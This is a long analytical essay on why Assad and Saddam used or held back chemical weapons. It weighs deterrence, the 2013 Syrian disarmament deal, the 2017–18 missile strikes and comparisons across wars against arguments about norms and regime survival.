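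But Obama also said that he had not ordered any military engagement in Syria. Assad could have concluded that the Americans wanted him gone but did not intend to remove him themselves. How he read the speech is unknown.

Assad's forces soon tested the threat with the small attacks that preceded the Ghouta massacre. In June 2013 the White House announced that the regime had used sarin on a small scale and promised the rebels more military support, but it did not bomb Syria. Sterner (2014), in *Dictators and Deterrence*, blames the failure to deter the Ghouta attack mainly on Washington's lack of credibility. He argues that the regime ignored Washington's implicit threats that spring and summer, and that Washington had no credibility left by the time it explicitly threatened force.

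### The disarmament deal

After Ghouta, Obama prepared to bomb Syria, but support was weak. The British parliament voted against taking part on 29 August, and two days later Obama said he would ask Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. On 9 September John Kerry, the secretary of state, said in an unplanned remark that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea within hours.

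According to PBS NewsHour's *Assad* (2013), Assad said on Russian television on 12 September that he was giving up the weapons because of Russia and that American threats "did not influence the decision". But Al Arabiya's *Assad* (2013) reports that in the same interview he made the handover conditional on the United States ending its threats and its arms deliveries to the rebels. This condition is probably better evidence of what worried him than his denial, since he had good reason to deny that he was giving in, and no need to bargain over the threats if he was indifferent to them. He did, however, surrender the declared stockpile even though the arms deliveries continued.

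Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, reached an agreement in Geneva on 14 September, the same day Syria formally submitted its accession to the CWC (United Nations, 2013). The agreement, set out in the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), gave Syria a week to list its agents, munitions and facilities. By November, inspectors were to finish their first visits to the declared sites, and Syria was to destroy its production and filling equipment. All remaining weapons and materials had to be gone by mid-2014. Inspectors would have an "immediate and unfettered right" to visit any site in the country.

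The two governments wanted the UN Security Council to punish violations under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose sanctions or authorise force. Horner reports in *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* that the Council unanimously endorsed the plan on 27 September, a few hours after the OPCW's executive council approved it. Notte found that the negotiators agreed quickly on most issues but not on Chapter VII. The compromise committed the Security Council to act against violations, but any penalty would need another resolution, which Russia could veto. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chlorine attacks.

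The removal went remarkably well for an operation during a civil war. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Removal of all declared chemicals from Syria a major achievement* (2014), Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, and more than 30 countries helped deal with them. The United States paid most of the cost, and Russia sent trucks and armoured personnel carriers. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission (2014), which supervised the work, announced on 23 June, only a week before the deadline, that the last 7.2% of the chemicals had left the country. Syria had also destroyed its declared munitions and production equipment, although twelve production facilities remained.

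At the time, the Arms Control Association thought the deal had permanently changed Assad's incentives. Its commentary on the *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) called the weapons "an enormous liability that cannot be used". Within months, Assad's forces were dropping chlorine. The prediction was more accurate for sarin, since no international investigation has attributed to the regime any sarin attack between Ghouta and March 2017.

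Syria had also kept some of its weapons, including the undeclared munitions described in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the authorities have since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Assad gave up most of his arsenal, including nearly everything he would have needed for a large nerve-agent campaign, but cheated enough to keep the option of smaller attacks.

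### The missile strikes of 2017 and 2018

The Obama administration did not bomb Syria over the chlorine attacks that began in 2014. Quillen thinks the weak response left Assad wondering where the red line now was. The evidence available to Assad suggested that the United States might launch missiles in response to sarin but would not do so in response to chlorine.

When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, he was more interested in fighting Islamic State than in Assad. Quillen reports that Moran, Bowen and Knopf think this may have reassured Assad too much, so that he concluded the danger of an American attack had passed. On 30 March the American ambassador to the UN said that removing Assad was no longer a priority, and five days later a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun.

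The first sarin bomb of that spring fell on Ltamenah on 24 March, before the ambassador spoke, so the order of events is less damning than it looks. Assad may have drawn his conclusion earlier, from Trump's election campaign or from the Russian veto in February. His commanders may also have been much more concerned with the rebel offensive near Hama than with American policy.

On 7 April 2017, two American destroyers fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase from which the aircraft had taken off. The United States warned Russia beforehand, and Syrian aircraft were soon flying from the base again. Knopf recalls that some commentators thought Trump had restored American credibility, while others called the strike a pinprick that could not deter anybody. He takes this disagreement as a sign that credibility is often ambiguous, even to experts.

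Both groups may have been partly right. No international investigation has found that the regime used sarin after Khan Shaykhun, so the strike may have deterred Assad from using it again. But his forces still dropped chlorine on Saraqib and Eastern Ghouta the following winter. Assad was also winning the war by then and had less need of either weapon.

On 14 April 2018, a week after the chlorine attack on Douma, American, British and French forces fired about a hundred missiles at three sites connected with the chemical weapons programme. This second strike was larger than the first, but it posed no danger to Assad's rule, and the American defence secretary, James Mattis, called it a one-off.

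The gap in GPPi's count after April 2018 is consistent with deterrence, but it is weak evidence that the strike worked, because the regime had few battles left in which to use gas. The rebel enclaves around Damascus had fallen, the rebels in the south surrendered that July, and in September Russia and Turkey arranged a truce in Idlib. After the chlorine attack at Kbanah in May 2019, the United States publicly blamed the regime but did not bomb it.

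### Why disarmament worked better than deterrence

Moran, Bowen and Knopf use three factors to explain the outcomes: the credibility of the threat, the balance of motivations (which side has more at stake), and assurance. They developed this framework in an earlier article, *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020), which covers 2012 and 2013. The article calls the disarmament a partial success. They think scholars and officials have paid too much attention to credibility.

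Moran, Bowen and Knopf think the balance of motivations favoured Assad, who was fighting for survival while the United States was enforcing a norm in somebody else's war. Because the rebels were a greater danger to him than air strikes, he could fully believe the American threat and still decide to use gas. They call the usual American approach "resolve plus bombs", in which a president talks tough and threatens to fire some missiles. Knopf considers that threat too small compared with what Assad stood to lose. One night of bombing at an airbase would have harmed him far less than losing the capital.

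Assad also had no assurance that he would be safe if he gave up his chemical weapons. The United States had called for his removal, and he had little reason to trust American promises after what had happened in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi had agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. Quillen reports that Gaddafi's fall made Assad doubt his own future if he disarmed.

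Knopf also cites Saddam, who he says expected an invasion whatever he did and so never told the Americans that he had no banned weapons. In fact, Iraq declared in December 2002 that it had none, and was invaded anyway. If anything, this gave Assad an even better reason to doubt that compliance would protect him.

Russia took a different lesson from Libya. It had allowed the UN to authorise force there on the understanding that the operation would be limited, but the operation ended with the fall of the government. Knopf says Russian diplomats were reportedly calling Syria "Libya on the Levant". Obama and Trump worried about the chaos that followed Gaddafi's death, and neither wanted to risk a jihadist takeover by bringing Assad down. Assad and Vladimir Putin may therefore have feared an American attempt at regime change that Washington was anxious to avoid.

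In Knopf's account, all three factors changed after Ghouta. The American threat became more credible because another chemical attack would clearly bring retaliation. The threat frightened Russia more than it did Assad, since Syria was Russia's last real ally in the Middle East. Russia told Assad that it could not protect him from an American attack unless he gave up the weapons, and that it would stand by him if he did. The arsenal had become a danger to him, and Russia's backing gave him an assurance that the United States could not.

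This account is persuasive about the American threat, but Russia's role is less clear. Russian aircraft did not join the war until September 2015, two years after the deal, and by then Assad had lost Idlib and Palmyra. If Russia promised in 2013 to keep him in power, it was slow to act. It may have promised only weapons and diplomatic protection against the United States, but that would have done little about the rebels, whom Assad feared most, according to the same book.

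The difficulty is smaller if Assad's stockpile was of little use against the rebels. He could then give it up without badly weakening his defences, especially as he still had chlorine and some hidden nerve agent. He would have been giving up less than it seemed at the time, and would have needed less assurance to accept the deal.

The United States may also have given Assad more assurance than the book acknowledges. The framework made the Syrian government primarily responsible for the disarmament mission's security, so the United States needed a functioning government in Damascus until at least mid-2014. Obama (2013), in *Statement on the Framework Agreement Between Russia and the United States*, said the world expected the regime to live up to its public commitments. A year earlier, he had been telling Assad to leave. Nobody promised Assad that he could stay in office, but he could see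 that bombing him out of power would have wrecked the disarmament operation.

Notte considers credible coercion of the Syrian government the most important reason for the disarmament deal, though she adds that American and Russian officials had good personal relations and experience of dismantling weapons together. One Russian diplomat told her that Assad's government "had a gun to its head". Russian officials would normally prefer to credit Russian diplomacy, so the admission deserves some weight. Sterner doubts that renewed American threats explain the pledge to disarm and thinks developments inside Syria probably mattered more. The regime had recovered some ground that summer. If that made Assad feel safer, he may have been more willing to give up the weapons, which would fit the view that danger had made him hold on to them.

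Notte's conclusion is compatible with most of the book's argument, because she explains the deal but expressly leaves open why deterrence failed after 2014. A threat credible enough to make a ruler surrender an arsenal he hardly needs can still be too mild to stop him from using gas when he thinks it will prevent a defeat at the front.

Compelling Assad to disarm worked better than deterring chemical attacks, but it was also an easier task. He had to act once, by a deadline, with inspectors watching. Deterrence could succeed only if every commander with access to chlorine refrained from using it for the rest of the war, even though a small attack was easy to deny. Successful deterrence is also harder to see, because nobody can count the sarin attacks that Assad considered and rejected.

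### Quillen's objections

In his review of the book, Quillen accepts that Assad's main aim was to stay in power but objects that the book sometimes infers Assad's fear from the use of sarin. This is also a practical problem, because even if the argument is right about past attacks, it gives officials no way to predict when the next one will come.

The argument can be tested against signs of danger that have nothing to do with gas.

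| Period | Danger to the regime, judged by other signs | Chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2012 | High: rebels hold Damascus suburbs and the prime minister defects | First recorded attack in late December |
| August 2013 | Mixed: gains elsewhere, but rebels remain close to the palace | Sarin at Ghouta |
| Spring 2015 | High: Idlib and Palmyra fall and the army runs short of men | Dozens of chlorine attacks, but no confirmed use of sarin |
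| March and April 2017 | Low nationally, but high around Hama | Sarin at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun |
| April 2018 | Low: the last enclave near Damascus is about to fall | Chlorine at Douma |

The spring of 2015 was one of the worst periods of the war for Assad, but the confirmed sarin attacks came in 2013 and 2017, when he was safer. This counts against the idea that he used sarin whenever his regime was in enough danger. Moran, Bowen and Knopf could answer that he had little sarin left by 2015, that he feared losing Russian support, or that he expected Russia to rescue him. Any of these may be true, but each needs its own evidence. He also did not use gas as his regime collapsed in 2024, which raises the same problem.

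Evidence from before an attack would be a better response to Quillen. It might include urgent requests to Moscow or Tehran for troops, orders recalling units to defend the capital, plans to move the Assad family abroad, or intelligence estimates of how long a front would hold. Researchers who did not know the dates of the chemical attacks could use these records to rate the danger to the regime week by week. They could then compare the ratings with the dates of the attacks, giving very dangerous weeks without gas as much weight as those with it.

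Some of this evidence may exist. Jeles reports that Syria has given files to the OPCW, and these may show who requested an attack and what reason he gave. Assessments of the wider war are more likely to be in army and intelligence archives, or in Moscow.

Quillen's other main objection is that three factors can explain almost any outcome. If Assad uses gas, a defender of the theory can say that the threat was not credible, that he cared too much about the battle, or that he lacked assurance. Credibility and assurance can also work against each other, because a government that makes its threat to attack more believable makes its promise not to attack less believable. A defender can therefore attribute one failure to too little assurance and the next to too much, which is roughly what the book does with Obama and Trump.

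The explanation may still be right, since the two presidents did send different signals. But the case has too few turning points to show which factor mattered most. If each of the three factors can only be high or low, they can combine in eight ways, and Quillen divides the book's story into only three phases. By Knopf's own account, all three factors changed at once in the one phase that ended in success. Testing the theory would require other cases in which only one factor changed and each was measured before the outcome was known. Quillen concludes that the book is stronger as a description of Syria than as a guide to future cases, which seems fair.

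### Threatening the regime itself

Moran, Bowen and Knopf think Washington should have threatened Assad's hold on power. The danger is that a ruler who expects to lose power anyway has little reason not to use chemical weapons. Such a threat could deter or provoke him, depending largely on whether he can escape it by complying.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Assad thought the United States had a 50% chance of bringing him down if he never used gas and a 60% chance if he did. Gas would add only ten percentage points to the risk. If Washington became more hostile in general and the figures rose to 70% and 80%, gas would still add only ten points, but his chance of surviving without it would fall from 50% to 30%. That would make him more desperate and, in the simple model, willing to give up more for any weapon that might help. If Washington instead reduced the first figure to 10% and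 left the second at 60%, gas would add 50 points to the risk, so the threat would deter him far more even though the punishment for using gas had not increased.

Such an assurance would have required Obama to tell Assad that he could stay in office as long as he killed people by other means, such as barrel bombs and shelling. Obama would not make that promise. He also could not easily threaten to overthrow Assad for using gas, since he feared what might replace Assad and did not want another war like Iraq. Assad therefore had reason to doubt both that he would be left in power if he gave up gas and that he would be overthrown if he used it.

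Nobody has produced good evidence that American threats provoked any particular gas attack. The evidence that a threat to the regime would have deterred one is hardly better, because Washington never clearly made such a threat. It came closest in June 2013, when it promised the rebels more aid as a punishment aimed at Assad's hold on power. The Ghouta attack followed two months later, but the aid was too small and slow to be a fair test, and Assad could assume that some of it would have come anyway.

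The outcome in September 2013 was more encouraging. An American bombing campaign might have tipped the war against Assad, even though Obama did not intend to overthrow him. Assad could avoid it by giving up his chemical weapons, Russia urged him to do so, and he surrendered most of them. A serious threat with a credible way to avoid it appears to have worked better than the vague warning of 2012 or the brief strikes of 2017 and 2018, although this is only one case.

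It would also be hard to repeat, because few threatened rulers have an ally that is both able to protect them and willing to make them disarm. Russian protection helped persuade Assad in 2013 to surrender the stockpile, but it continued after he broke the agreement, which made it safer for him to use the chemical weapons he had left. Russia blocked sanctions at the UN and ended the mandate of the joint team that identified the attackers, and the presence of its forces made any large American strike riskier.

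## Comparison across wars: threatened regimes that held back and secure ones that did not

Saddam and Assad both used gas, and both spent years in danger of losing power, but two cases cannot show that the danger caused the attacks. Suppose that two of ten threatened regimes with chemical weapons used them, and so did twenty of a hundred secure ones. The rate would be one in five in both groups, so danger would make no difference. Someone who studied only the two threatened users would still find danger in every case of use.

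The comparison needs threatened regimes that did not use chemical weapons and secure regimes that did, and it must exclude regimes that had none to use. Iraq in 2003 is therefore not a case of restraint. Saddam was about to lose power that March and used no chemical weapons, but the Special Advisor to the DCI judges that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. Saddam's son Uday reportedly tried to obtain chemical weapons for the war, but investigators found no evidence that Iraq obtained any.

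### Sorting the cases

The table sorts fourteen episodes by the danger to the regime, judged by signs such as lost territory and enemy advances. It lists episodes instead of countries because a ruler's position can change completely within a few years. The last column records whether anyone could have punished the regime severely for using gas.

| Episode | Danger to the regime | Use of chemical weapons | Severe punishment likely? |
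|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq against Iran, 1986 | High: al-Faw falls and Basra is under threat | Yes | No |
| Syria, spring 2015 | High: Idlib and Palmyra fall | Yes, chlorine | No, judging by the response to earlier chlorine attacks |
| Iraq against the uprising, March 1991 | High: rebels hold cities in the north and south | Yes, on a small scale | Possibly, as coalition troops were still in Iraq |
| Rhodesia, mid to late 1970s | High: the guerrillas are growing stronger and allies are withdrawing | Yes | No |
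| Germany, 1944–45 | High: Allied armies are closing in | Not on the battlefield | Yes |
| Iraq against the coalition, February 1991 | High by outside signs, though Saddam expected to survive | No | Yes |
| Libya, 2011 | High: rebels with NATO air support take the capital | None known | Yes |
| Syria, November–December 2024 | High: the army collapses | None known | Unclear |
| Iran, 1988 | Fairly high: its army is losing ground fast | Little or none (disputed) | Yes |
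| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Low: Italy is the invader | Yes | No |
| Japan in China, from 1937 | Low at first: Japan is the invader | Yes | No |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Low: the war is far from Cairo | Yes | No |
| Iraq against the Kurds, August 1988 | Low: Iran has accepted a ceasefire | Yes | No |
| United States in the Pacific, 1943–45 | Low | No | No |

A threat to the regime is, by itself, a poor predictor of gas use in these episodes. Four of the nine threatened regimes used gas, while the other five did not use it in battle or barely did. Four of the five secure regimes also used it. These proportions are not true rates, because the table contains well-known episodes rather than a random sample. The United States, the one secure regime in the table that did not use gas, represents many secure governments that owned gas and left it in storage.

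The likelihood of punishment predicts chemical weapons use better than the threat to a regime's survival does. Most of the threatened regimes that held back faced an enemy able to hurt them badly in return, and most of the regimes that used chemical weapons did not. Hindsight may exaggerate this pattern, because it is easy to find a frightening enemy once we know that a ruler held back. The United States in the Pacific does not fit the pattern, and Assad in 2024 probably doesn't either.

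### Threatened regimes that held back

Nazi Germany had nerve agents and lost the war without using them in battle. Hermann Ochsner, the general in charge of Germany's chemical troops, later explained that it had not used gas against the Normandy landings because the Allies controlled the air and starting gas warfare "might have had incalculable consequences for our homeland". This reasoning explains Germany's restraint in 1944 better than its restraint in April 1945, when the Allies had already ruined much of the homeland and Hitler had little left to protect.

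Hitler's restraint did not extend to people who could not strike back. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, points out that his regime killed millions of civilians with poison gas. The gassing began while the regime still controlled most of Europe, so fear of defeat cannot have been the reason.

Assad's fall is the hardest case for the survival explanation, as Quillen argued in his review of the book by Moran, Bowen and Knopf. There is some support for their answer that the Syrian army was too weak and collapsed too quickly. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports that soldiers abandoned their positions and the rebels met minimal resistance. It lists war fatigue, corruption, neglect of the army and weakened allies among the causes. According to Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, Russian officers had reportedly left the north-western front, so Syrian units that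 had relied on them for years had to organise a serious defence alone.

But the air force was still bombing civilian and medical targets after the offensive began on 27 November, though less often than in October, according to *Syria Revisited*. The government could therefore presumably have carried out a chlorine attack, at least in the first few days. During the offensive, Hall warned in *Syrian Rebels’ Surprise Offensive Highlights Assad Regime’s Weakness* that attacks on opposition areas could involve chemical weapons.

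Assad probably had some banned weapons left as well. The Arms Control Association's *Fate of Syrian Chemical Weapons Uncertain After Assad’s Fall* cites reports that Israel began bombing suspected chemical storage sites almost as soon as he fled. Inspectors have since found undeclared munitions, but nobody has shown how many were usable in 2024.

A more convincing reason for Assad's restraint is that gas could not have helped him in time. In 2015 his forces had mostly dropped chlorine on towns behind the front, as a punishment that might wear the population down over months. In 2024 he had only eleven days before his government fell. Russia also gave him asylum, and it might have been less willing to do so after a massacre in his last week. There is no evidence that he considered this, but few other penalties could still matter to a ruler about to fall.

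If this is right, the survival explanation needs a limit. Danger may make gas more attractive only while the ruler still has working forces and enough time for the attacks to matter. Iraq in 1986 and Syria in 2015 met this condition, but Germany in its last weeks and Syria in December 2024 did not. Since the limit comes from the same cases it explains, it needs to be tested on other cases.

Muammar Gaddafi's Libya is a weaker test. Cross lists Libya among the users of chemical weapons in 1987, when Gaddafi was fighting in Chad and was fairly safe at home. He is not known to have used any in 2011, when he lost his capital and was then killed. He had given up his weapons programmes in 2003, but The Trench reports that undeclared shells filled with mustard agent turned up in Libya in November 2011, in crates with Persian markings. It is unclear whether his troops could have used them, and NATO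 aircraft were already overhead.

### Iran's conduct

The Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*, a study of Iraqi intelligence files on Iran's programme, raises the possibility that the shells in Libya came from Iran, perhaps in exchange for Libyan mines or missiles.

For most of the war, Iran had little means of answering Iraq's gas attacks in kind. People often cite it as the model of restraint because it suffered these attacks for years and hardly ever retaliated with chemical weapons. When Iraq invaded in the autumn of 1980, the Iranian regime was in great danger and had no known chemical weapons. From 1982 to 1987, Iran was mostly on the offensive. As late as December 1986, Iraqi intelligence judged that Iran had no effective chemical weapons and could make only small amounts of mustard agent. Western governments had tightened export controls in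 1984 because of Iraq's attacks, and this made it harder for Iran to build a stockpile.

It is still disputed whether Iran used its few chemical weapons. The Iraqi files record six Iranian attacks with mustard, one with phosgene (a choking agent) and one with an unidentified gas between April 1987 and May 1988. Iraqi troops also captured 141 mortar shells containing mustard. Iraqi chemists tested one and found that its contents differed from the mustard in Iraq's own shells. The Wilson Center takes the files seriously because they were secret and their claims are modest. For example, they contain no claim that Iran was responsible for Halabja.

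Zanders, writing on The Trench, is more sceptical. He argues that a few munitions do not amount to a capacity for chemical warfare, and that Iraqi officers may have blamed Iran for their own accidents. That suspicion is reasonable, because the Wilson Center itself thinks Iraqi gas injured far more Iraqi soldiers than Iranian gas did. Another possibility, mentioned in the files, is that Iran had fired captured Iraqi shells.

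It seems plausible but unproven that Iran used chemical weapons on a small scale in the last two years of the war. Even if every entry in the Iraqi files is accurate, Iran carried out eight chemical attacks in about fourteen months, while Iraq was firing thousands of chemical munitions. Iran was losing badly by the summer of 1988, and it accepted a ceasefire instead of trying to escalate.

Iran's leaders said that Islam and morality forbade them to use gas. The Wilson Center suspects that they may have fallen back on this position because their stocks were small and they feared an even larger Iraqi attack. The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict the same behaviour. The Geneva Protocol does little to explain Iran's restraint, since it left Iran free to retaliate in kind.

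### Iraq in 1991

Iraq provides the best comparison because the two cases involve the same ruler and are only weeks apart. In January and February 1991, Saddam Hussein did not use gas against the American-led coalition that had come to drive his army out of Kuwait, but in March his forces used it against his own people.

The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam came out of the war with Iran convinced that chemical weapons could save his regime. By August 1990, Iraq had deployed 1,000 chemical bombs and 50 missile warheads, according to the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence.

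Iraq seems to have held back its chemical weapons mainly because it feared an American nuclear attack. *Iraq versus the United States*, a study that draws on captured Iraqi records, finds that Iraqi leaders often discussed the possibility. In November 1990 Tariq Aziz warned his colleagues that using chemical weapons would give the Americans an excuse for such an attack. Officials planned the evacuation of Baghdad, studied what a 20-kiloton bomb would do to the city and held a large evacuation drill in December. American leaders, however, had little interest in using nuclear weapons.

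Saddam also kept tighter control of the gas than of other drastic measures. He let commanders in the field decide when to set fire to some of Kuwait's oil installations, but he had a trusted bodyguard run a separate system of code words in case he wanted to switch missiles from conventional to unconventional warheads. Some evidence suggests that he authorised commanders in advance to use chemical and biological missiles, but the discussions of this option were about responding to a nuclear attack on Baghdad.

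The Americans also threatened Saddam's regime directly. Terrill (2009), in *Escalation and Intrawar Deterrence During Limited Wars in the Middle East*, describes a meeting in Geneva on 9 January 1991 at which Secretary of State James Baker warned Aziz that if Iraq used chemical weapons, the American aim would become "the elimination of the current Iraq regime". This was close to the kind of threat that Moran, Bowen and Knopf think would have worked better on Assad, because it put Saddam's rule at stake and offered him a way to keep it. But it cannot have been the original reason for Saddam's restraint, since Aziz had given his own warning two months earlier.

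Terrill adds that Saddam did not think he needed gas. He believed the Americans could not bear heavy losses, and told his staff that Iraq would win even if it lost four soldiers for every American. He also knew that gas did less harm to troops with protective equipment. In *Chemical Weapons and the Gulf War*, Cigar (1992) suggests that the speed of the American campaign made gas harder to use effectively. Terrill warns that a more desperate leader might have acted differently.

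The 1991 Gulf War is weaker evidence against the survival explanation than it first appears, because Saddam thought he would survive, even though an outsider would have said he was in great danger. He seems to have lost that confidence by 24 February, when the ground attack began and he told colleagues that the Americans wanted to destroy Iraq entirely. He still did not use gas, though the ground war lasted only about four days.

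The revolt that followed was a more immediate threat to his rule. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, fighting broke out in Basra and Najaf on 1 March and spread within days to all the main Shia cities of the south. By 20 March Kurdish forces had captured every city in the north.

For years, outsiders could not establish whether Iraq had used gas against this uprising. The US Department of Defense's *Possible Post War Use of Chemical War Agents Against Civilians by Iraq* (2000) found no definitive evidence. Its investigators interviewed more than 100 front-line medical staff who had treated soldiers and refugees, and none reported injuries they attributed to Iraqi chemical attacks on the rebels. But most of the fighting was too far from American lines for soldiers to see, and the investigators did not rule out an attack.

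The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991* summarises what several former members of the chemical weapons programme later told the Iraq Survey Group. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ordered chemical munitions prepared on or around 7 March, and helicopters dropped between 10 and 32 sarin bombs on rebels near Karbala. The bombs probably malfunctioned. After an angry telephone call about the failure, helicopters dropped up to 200 tear gas bombs near Karbala and Najaf.

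There is better evidence that Iraq used sarin than that sarin made any difference. The Special Advisor to the DCI writes that Iraq used chemical weapons "successfully" to help crush the revolt, but that seems too strong, since the first attacks probably failed and the same findings list the casualties as unknown.

Iraqi officials still feared punishment in March. Coalition troops remained in southern Iraq, and the officials decided against mustard gas because others could easily detect it. They accepted the risk of an American response but tried to reduce it, as the simple model would predict for a regime in great danger. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that such danger can make a regime accept a risk it would otherwise avoid.

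It is still not a clean test, because the enemy had also changed, from a coalition with gas masks and nuclear weapons to rebels with neither. Iraq had also gassed Kurds in August 1988, when its leaders were in little danger, so they did not need to be desperate to use gas on people who could not retaliate. The risk from the nearby coalition distinguishes March 1991 from that campaign. It is also unclear whether Saddam personally approved the order.

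### Secure regimes that used gas

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and used gas within months. Ethiopian forces could not reach Italy, and Benito Mussolini's government was in no danger of falling. A long and embarrassing war might have hurt him, but that is true of almost any ruler who starts a war, so counting it as existential pressure would make the term too broad to distinguish threatened regimes from secure ones.

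Japan was also the invader when it used gas in China. Its forces had been using gas against the Chinese for years before its rulers came under real threat late in the Second World War. Cross thinks fear of retaliation may have kept the Allied and Axis powers from gassing one another, but it did much less to protect people who were unprepared and could not strike back.

Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen between 1963 and 1967, after sending troops to support the republican side in a civil war. The war was expensive and went badly for Egypt. The royalists could humiliate the Egyptian government, but they had no means of overthrowing it.

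The cases of Italy, Japan and Egypt show that a regime may use gas even when its survival is not threatened. Such a threat may still matter, since a regime can have more than one reason to use gas. All three countries fought enemies that had poor protection against gas and no powerful ally that would retaliate on their behalf. Iran was in much the same position as those enemies in the early 1980s, as were the Syrian rebels for most of their war.

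### Rhodesia

The white minority government of Rhodesia fits the survival explanation better than most. Rhodesia, a British colony in rebellion, had been under international sanctions since 1965 and depended on Portugal and South Africa. Portuguese support ended after a coup in Lisbon in 1974, and South African help became unreliable after 1975. Meanwhile, the guerrillas were recruiting rapidly. Cross, a former American intelligence analyst who wrote a book on the Rhodesian programme, finds that people in the security services had concluded they could not win with conventional forces alone. The security services then used chemical and biological agents against guerrillas in their camps and among their supporters in the villages.

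Cross has found no evidence that Rhodesian officials even discussed how other countries might react to their use of chemical agents. If the Rhodesian sources are credible, these agents at times caused more guerrilla casualties than conventional operations did.

But Cross also writes that Rhodesia had very little to lose, because it was already isolated and under heavy sanctions. The programme was secret, and Western diplomats and journalists did not report it. In the simple model, the expected penalty was close to zero, so even a secure government might have made the same choice. To separate the effect of danger from the effect of having little to lose, one would need a regime in similar danger that still had trade and alliances to lose.

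### The statistical dispute

Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar used a larger dataset to test whether norms or deterrence better explain why states with chemical weapons seldom used them against other states in the twentieth century. They concluded that norms do, although they acknowledged that their measures of the norm's strength were experimental.

One study reported 222 cases of chemical weapons use in wars between states. A reply in the same journal rechecked the data and found that 222 was the number of pairs of countries at war, whether or not either used gas. Only 29 pairs met the study's threshold for a violation, and 6 of those did not involve chemical weapons use. Some of the six concerned expanding bullets or biological weapons. The other 23 came from four conflicts: the First World War, Italy's war in Ethiopia, Japan's war in China and the Iran-Iraq war.

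The First World War accounts for 18 of the 23. These were not 18 separate decisions, because a government that had decided to use gas against one member of an alliance was likely to use it against the others. Most of the decline in the data therefore reflects the difference between that war and all later ones. With so few wars, it is very hard to separate the effect of the norm from that of other changes during the century. Treaties against gas multiplied, but armies also acquired masks, armoured vehicles and faster ways of moving.

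The reply stresses this second change. Gas is less useful against modern armies that are mobile, dispersed and protected, so most governments may simply have preferred other weapons. The Iran-Iraq war, with its trenches and massed infantry, was an exception. The reply also credits deterrence in several cases, including Germany in 1944 and Iraq in 1991, and says a single cause probably doesn't explain them all.

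The criticism of the data is sound. The original finding may still be correct, though these figures give it little support.

Neither the original study nor the reply tested whether danger to a regime affects its use of chemical weapons. The original study left out civil wars, in which rulers are particularly likely to face overthrow. The reply presents a new list of verified first uses from 1900 to 2019, counting each user once per conflict. It finds that use inside states has continued into this century while use between states has not, and that most uses in the last eighty years involved attacks on civilians. The list gives a better picture of where and against whom chemical weapons are used. But any list of users, like the pair of Saddam and Assad, leaves out everyone who had gas and did not use it.

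### Last resort and the strength of the norm

Even if threatened rulers use gas more readily, the implications for the norm are unclear. Quillen's *The Use of Chemical Weapons by Arab States* (2017) compares Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria. In Cross's summary, these governments turned to gas after their conventional forces had failed in long wars that strained their economies, damaged their standing abroad and threatened vital assets. Quillen regards this as evidence that the norm is strong, because the rulers treated gas as a last resort.

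Cross draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks norms "go out the window" when a regime is fighting for survival, and that each use of chemical weapons without an effective response weakens the norms further. In his view, only a credible threat of military action is likely to prevent the use of gas.

Quillen's category of last resort is broader than existential pressure. It covers Egypt, whose war in Yemen was long and failing, but the survival explanation does not, because Egypt's government was secure at home. The two men agree on much of the history and disagree mainly about why rulers waited, which could have several causes. Iraq used more gas as its factories produced more, so part of its apparent reluctance was shortage. A ruler may also wait because he fears air strikes or thinks ordinary weapons work better.

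A better test is whether rulers keep using gas after the danger passes. If they use it only because they have run out of alternatives, they should stop once they are winning. Iraq was winning in 1988 and Syria in 2018, and neither stopped. This counts against Quillen's explanation, at least for those two regimes. Once they had broken the ban, they seem to have treated gas as one weapon among several.

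Assad's restraint in 2024 is a problem for both Quillen and Cross. He had reached the point at which Quillen would expect him to use gas as a last resort and Cross would expect the norm against it to give way. Either can reply that gas was no longer any use to him, but then the case is not evidence about the norm.

Records of the first decision to use gas would be better evidence than anything rulers said later. They would support Quillen's view if they showed that officials had gas, expected it to help and still delayed using it because it was forbidden. They would support Cross's if officials discussed only supply, weather and the likely foreign response. The published Iraqi recordings seem to fit Cross's view better, but they date from 1984 and later, after Iraq had started using gas.

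Researchers could also compare gas with a less stigmatized weapon, such as aerial bombs. Syrian aircraft bombed rebel cities for about nine months before the first recorded chemical attack in December 2012. Assad already had a large chemical arsenal, so supply cannot explain the delay. American warnings might explain it from July onwards, but not during the spring. If Syrian files record commanders asking for gas in those months and Assad refusing, his reasons would be the most direct evidence yet of whether the ban influenced him.

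## Whether the ban weakened or held

A ruler can break a ban without weakening it for anyone else. Assad's forces used gas for more than six years, but officials in other countries may have concluded that it brought him missile strikes and disgrace, and very little territory. A ban can also weaken while nobody breaks it, if governments privately decide that gas would be acceptable in a bad enough war. Whether the ban kept its force elsewhere therefore depends mostly on what other governments did after the attacks, rather than on why Saddam and Assad used gas.

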